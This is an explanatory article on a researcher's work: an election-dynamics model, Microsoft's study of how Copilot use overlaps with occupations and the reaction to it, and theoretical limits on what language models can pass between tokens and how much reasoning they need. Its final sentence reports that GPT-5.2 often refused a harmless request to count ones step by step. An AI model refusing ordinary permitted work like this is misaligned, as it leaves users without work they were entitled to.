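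Their model has many plurality elections in each generation, all with the same number of candidates and with voters spread evenly over the line. Each candidate takes the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous generation. Positions that win often therefore become more common, much as successful genes do. (Biologists use the same mathematics, called replicator dynamics.)

The team proved that candidates converge on the center when each election has two, three or four candidates, provided the starting positions are symmetric and include some near the center. With five or more, they do not converge, and in simulations they tended to form two clusters, at about 1/4 and 3/4. This looks a lot like a two-party system, even though the model has no parties and nobody plans ahead.

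This happens because a candidate with close rivals on both sides gets very few votes. If five candidates stand at 0.40, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, the middle one gets 2% of the vote and the outer two get 44% each. Candidates in the next generation then copy the outer positions. With fewer candidates, a moderate is less likely to have close rivals on both sides, and the votes available in the center make up for the risk.

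The difference between elections with four and five candidates persisted when a small share of candidates chose positions at random. It also appeared in simulations with other distributions of voters, and when candidates could copy winners from several earlier generations. The number of candidates is an input to the model, so the model does not explain why five people would keep running when most of them lose. The team studied only plurality, so the paper does not show where candidates would end up if they copied the winners of IRV elections.

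## Research at Microsoft on AI, work and reasoning

At Microsoft, Tomlinson has mainly studied which kinds of work people use AI for and which problems language models can solve. The first question led to *Working with AI*, which Tomlinson wrote with Sonia Jaffe, Will Wang, Scott Counts and Siddharth Suri. They posted it in July 2025 with the subtitle *Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI*, and later revised it and changed the subtitle to *Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*.

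Tomlinson and colleagues studied what people were already doing with AI, whereas many earlier studies predicted what it could do for each occupation. They took a random sample of 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They used the second sample only to measure satisfaction, because people who leave ratings may not be typical.

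### Matching conversations to work activities

To connect conversations with occupations, the team used O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations into tasks and work activities. O\*NET lists about 19,000 tasks, each specific to one occupation, and groups them into 332 broader activities that many occupations share, such as editing documents. The team matched conversations to these activities because someone who asks a chatbot to fix a paragraph could be doing part of many different jobs.

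GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did the matching. It summarized each conversation in the style of an O\*NET activity. The team's software then ranked all 332 activities by their similarity to the summary, and GPT-4o classified each one as applying or not, in batches of 20.

It did this separately for the user goal (what the person is trying to accomplish) and the AI action (what the chatbot does to help). If someone asks how to fix a computer and Copilot suggests solutions, the user goal is resolving a computer problem and the AI action is advising someone about technology. The conversation is evidence that AI can help people who fix computers and can do part of the work of people who give technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the user goal and the AI action had no activities in common.

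### The AI applicability score

The AI applicability score measures how far successful chatbot use overlaps with the work activities of an occupation. For user goals, the score of occupation *i* is

$$a_i = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

The sum runs over the occupation's activities, and each term has four parts:

- **Coverage** is 1 if activity *j* makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use (*f<sub>j</sub>*), and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that is the equivalent of about 50 conversations devoted entirely to the activity.
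- **Completion** (*c<sub>j</sub>*) is the share of the activity's conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, as judged by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini.
- **Scope** (*s<sub>j</sub>*) is the share in which Copilot showed that it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity.
- **Importance** (*w<sub>ij</sub>*) is the activity's weight in the occupation, based on surveys of workers. The weights add up to 1.

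Suppose an occupation has three activities, and Copilot users do the first two often enough to count:

| Activity | Importance | Covered | Completion × scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | yes | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Second | 0.3 | yes | 0.54 | 0.162 |
| Third | 0.2 | no | not counted | 0 |

The user-goal score is 0.362. The team calculates the AI-action score the same way, but leaves out tasks that involve touching or moving things, which a chatbot cannot do. The overall score is the average of the two.

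The scores are useful mainly for comparing occupations, because the ranking is much more stable than the scores themselves. A score of 0.362 does not mean that AI can do 36% of the job. The level depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, which the team chose because it separates occupations well. To show the effect of the threshold, they counted the workers who have at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in the data. Almost no workers meet this criterion with a threshold of 1%, and almost all do with 0.01%.

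### What the team found

People used Copilot mostly for information work, such as looking things up, writing and explaining. Media and communication workers had the highest average score of any occupational group (0.38), followed by sales representatives for services (0.35). Computer occupations scored 0.29, and forest and conservation workers scored lowest, at 0.03. Most occupations had some overlap, because most jobs involve handling some information.

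Coverage has by far the most influence on the ranking, but completion and scope change it a lot for some occupations. Graphic designers would be in the top 3% on coverage alone, but they end up near the middle because Copilot often failed at visual design in 2024. Telemarketers move up from 69th to 8th because Copilot was good at the communication tasks in their work.

The scores correlate at 0.73 with predictions by Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors, who had estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. This supports both measures fairly well, since one comes from expert judgment and the other from use. However, both treat a job as a list of separate O\*NET tasks, so they could share any errors this causes.

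The correlation with wages is only 0.13, whereas earlier studies found that AI was much more relevant to well-paid work. Part of the difference comes from weighting occupations by their number of workers, because sales and office jobs have high scores and employ many people at fairly low wages. If every occupation counts equally, the correlation rises to 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

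The labels behind these results are noisy. Three of the authors labeled a sample of conversations by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. On the 100 conversations reserved for the final test, kappa was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the model. Both pairs agreed on well over 90% of individual labels, but mainly because nearly all of the 332 activities clearly don't apply to any given conversation. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but a larger sample would not correct any consistent bias in the model toward some activities.

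### The list of 40 jobs

The July 2025 version listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Interpreters and translators came first, historians second and passenger attendants third. (The team had not yet excluded physical tasks from the AI-action score. They did that with GPT-5, which came out in August.)

Many readers took the top 40 as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate. A typical headline, from Windows Central, was *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles, according to Microsoft's latest research* (2025). Fore (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI*, an update of a July 2025 Fortune article, that the list went viral and that professionals called its jobs "most at risk".

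Tomlinson told reporters that the score showed "where AI might change how work is done, not take away or replace jobs", and added that AI supported many tasks but that the research did not indicate it could fully perform any single occupation. In August the authors replied at more length in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*. They wrote that the study drew no conclusions about jobs being eliminated and that a job is more than a collection of tasks. O\*NET might list "writing reports", for example, but not the judgment and expertise needed to write them well. They also noted that it is nearly impossible to tell which Copilot conversations were for work and which for leisure.

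Some journalists were skeptical. Gizmodo's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* said it made sense for Microsoft to want to play down how disruptive its technology could be. Windows Central argued that if AI lets one person do the work of two, companies will probably use that to justify smaller teams, and noted that Microsoft was thought to have laid off over 15,000 people that year.

All five authors worked for Microsoft, so the conflict of interest is real. They have published their figures for each activity and occupation, but not the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the labeling. However, the July version already warned that it would be a mistake to infer job losses from the scores, so the authors did not add that warning in response to the press. The latest version explains that cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers grew because branches became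 cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

The scores measure how much AI use overlaps with work activities, and an employer could respond to a large overlap by cutting jobs, adding them or leaving them alone. Tomlinson's statement accurately describes what the score measures, but neither it nor the study is evidence that AI will leave jobs in place.

### Later uses of the scores

The US government now uses the scores in career information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure, from low to very high. It combines three measures of what AI could do in theory with two measures of actual use, one from *Working with AI* and one from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The bureau converts each measure to a percentile rank. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and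 averages the two usage ranks, so the Microsoft scores determine half of the combined usage rank. A clustering algorithm groups occupations that are similar on both results.

According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the categories do not forecast job losses and that the usage measures do not show whether people in an occupation used AI at work.

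In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked how employment had changed in the jobs on the two lists of 40. They could match 38 of the highest-scoring occupations and 35 of the lowest-scoring ones to earlier data. From 2019 to 2024, employment rose by 4.05% in the high-scoring group and fell by about 1.3% in the low-scoring group. Results varied widely within the high-scoring group, where the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of sales representatives for services rose by 14%.

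This is weak evidence that AI was not reducing employment. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the period was before chatbots were in wide use, and the pandemic affected both groups. In 2024, employment fell slightly in the high-scoring group, from 8.66 to 8.62 million, and grew by 2.38% in the low-scoring group. That is the opposite of the result for the whole period, but one year is too short to show a trend.

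### Do people change how they use AI?

Copilot use became more varied during the nine months that *Working with AI* covers. The number of user goals that made up 75% of activity rose from 20 in the first month to 28 in the last. This may be because people discover new uses as they gain experience.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, posted in May 2026, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that this mostly did not happen. Rebecca Hicke, a researcher at Cornell, did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research. To study new users, the two left out everyone who had used Bing Copilot from January to March 2024. They followed 11,905 of the remaining users from April through September and compared them with a random sample of the remaining conversations from each day.

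In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and sentences became about 1.5 times as long. Individual users changed much less. Their messages became only 6 to 10% more complex, and they tried 10 to 30% fewer kinds of tasks over time. The most active users wrote longer messages and used Copilot for more professional tasks from the start.

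Most of the overall change came from new users with different habits. If 100 people use a chatbot for lookups 60% of the time and 100 newcomers do so 40% of the time, the overall share falls to 50% even though nobody has changed their habits. To check this, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on no more than four days, and found that those who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Tomlinson's work on choice set confounding deals with a similar problem, in which differences between people look like an effect of the options.

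They repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where individual habits also usually changed much less than overall use. This evidence is weaker because they could tell WildChat users apart only by IP address. They concluded that people may need active help to find better uses for AI. But the Copilot data cover only six months, and averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions.

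The paper also raises doubts about the completion labels in *Working with AI*. Hicke and Tomlinson tested the same kind of labels on WildChat conversations. Agreement between the model and each of two human judges was low (kappa of 0.29 and 0.12), as was agreement between the judges (0.25). Many of the conversations that the model labeled incomplete contained no real task, such as those where the user only said "Hi". Unreliable completion labels probably have little effect on the overall ranking of occupations, which depends mostly on coverage.

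### Copilot in the workplace

The other study of May 2026, *AI in the Enterprise*, addresses the problem that Bing Copilot conversations may have nothing to do with work. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot Chat, which companies buy as part of Microsoft's office software. They estimated that 82 to 89% of use was for work. All five people who wrote *Working with AI* took part in the study.

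Writing and editing made up more than 20% of user goals. In earlier data, from June to September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of use, while requests to improve a text rose from under 22% to 28.5%.

Computer and mathematical jobs had an AI applicability score of 0.64, and administrative support and the arts both scored 0.55. These scores are much higher than those in *Working with AI*, but the product, the users and the labeling model were all different, and the level of the score depends on what people use the product for. The increase therefore doesn't show that AI became twice as useful. The ranking is a better comparison, and information work again ranked well above physical work.

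Counts and colleagues also looked for work that people rarely do with Copilot. In consulting, activities missing from the data make up an estimated 46.9% of the work. The team suggests that use could grow in gaps like this. That is plausible for tasks such as checking data in banks, for which people use Copilot less than the team expected. But the conclusion is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and some gaps may exist because a chatbot is not much help with the task.

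### Why some problems are hard for language models

Tomlinson's second line of work at Microsoft is more theoretical. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does separate calculations for each one. A mechanism called attention lets the calculations for each token use results from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the model has to process the beginning of a text without information about what follows.

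In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Tobias Schnabel, Tomlinson, Adith Swaminathan and Jennifer Neville proposed that language models fail at some problems because they can pass only a small amount of information accurately from earlier tokens to later ones. To study the idea mathematically, they defined a simplified model called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Schnabel and Tomlinson contributed equally to the paper.

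A BAPO has to solve a problem after someone cuts the input into two parts at an arbitrary point. It can see all of the second part, but it gets only two kinds of information about the first:

- a summary of at most *a* bits, written without any knowledge of the second part
- at most *b* tokens, chosen with knowledge of the second part, but without comparing the tokens in the first part with one another

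Its computing power is otherwise unlimited, so only communication restricts what it can solve. A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if the communication must grow with the input's length.

Looking up the item at a given position in a list is easy, because the BAPO needs to fetch only one token. Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros is hard. If the cut falls in the middle of 1,000 digits, the first part can contain anywhere from 0 to 500 ones. Recording that number takes 9 bits, and for a string of a million digits it takes 19 bits.

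The proof that a short summary is not enough uses the pigeonhole principle. A 3-bit summary has only eight possible values, so among nine possible first parts with different numbers of ones, at least two must get the same summary. Suppose these two have 240 and 250 ones out of 500. If the second part has 255 ones out of 500, the totals are 495 and 505, so the correct answers are different. The BAPO receives the same summary in both cases, so its answer to one of them must be wrong. The full proof also arranges the digits so that the tokens the BAPO fetches don't reveal the difference.

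Another BAPO-hard problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. Following a chain of logical implications is a problem of this kind.

The team tested GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models of the time without step-by-step reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, even the large models did no better than guessing when the input had 200 items. The same difference appeared in more realistic tasks. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones (easy) than at deciding whether most reviews were positive (hard).

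These results fit the theory well, but they do not explain why the models could pass on so little information. Other theoretical work implies that a model with this architecture could in principle solve the majority problem, so the limit is a hypothesis about how trained models behave rather than a proven property of the architecture.

### How reasoning helps, and how much of it is needed

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around the limit by splitting a hard problem into easy steps. A model that writes down a running count of the ones needs only the last count and the next digit at each step. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, with enough steps, a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and three fetched tokens can solve any problem a computer can. It simulates a computer one operation at a time, which could take an impractical number of steps.

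In their experiments, reasoning limited to about 250 words helped the ordinary models only modestly. Without that limit, two models trained to reason at length, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well on the hard problems but sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

In February 2026 the same four researchers followed up with *Reasoning About Reasoning*, a paper on how much reasoning is necessary (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026). They proved that for three hard problems, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The problems are majority, finding a path in a network, and checking whether a list contains two numbers that, when added to the last number in the list, give a multiple of a given number. The amount of computation grows faster still, at least with the square of the input size, because each new token can depend on all the earlier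 ones.

They also looked for methods that come close to these minimums, and found a loophole in the original model. If a BAPO first copies out the whole input, one side contains a complete copy wherever the cut falls. Since each side has unlimited computing power, the BAPO can solve any problem, including those that no computer can solve. The team closed the loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same limits could also compute the summary. Under this rule, the list problem needs a number of tokens proportional to its length, which matches the minimum. Their method for majority uses slightly more, because larger counts take more tokens to write.

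Some hard problems need less reasoning. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to jump from entry to entry a given number of times. The number of reasoning tokens depends on the number of jumps, so 100 jumps take about 100 tokens even in a list of 10,000 entries.

The team tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on inputs of up to about 100 items. Its accuracy fell to about chance without reasoning and was nearly perfect with reasoning at every setting. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. This agrees with the theory, but a model that went through every item even when it didn't need to would produce the same pattern. Limiting the reasoning is a better test. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, GPT-5.2 made more mistakes as the inputs grew, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect results on the path and list problems.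 The model used more than that without a limit, so its reasoning could be shorter even if it must grow with the input.

On the majority problem, however, when the team turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones step by step in its answer, the model often refused or went straight to a wrong total.
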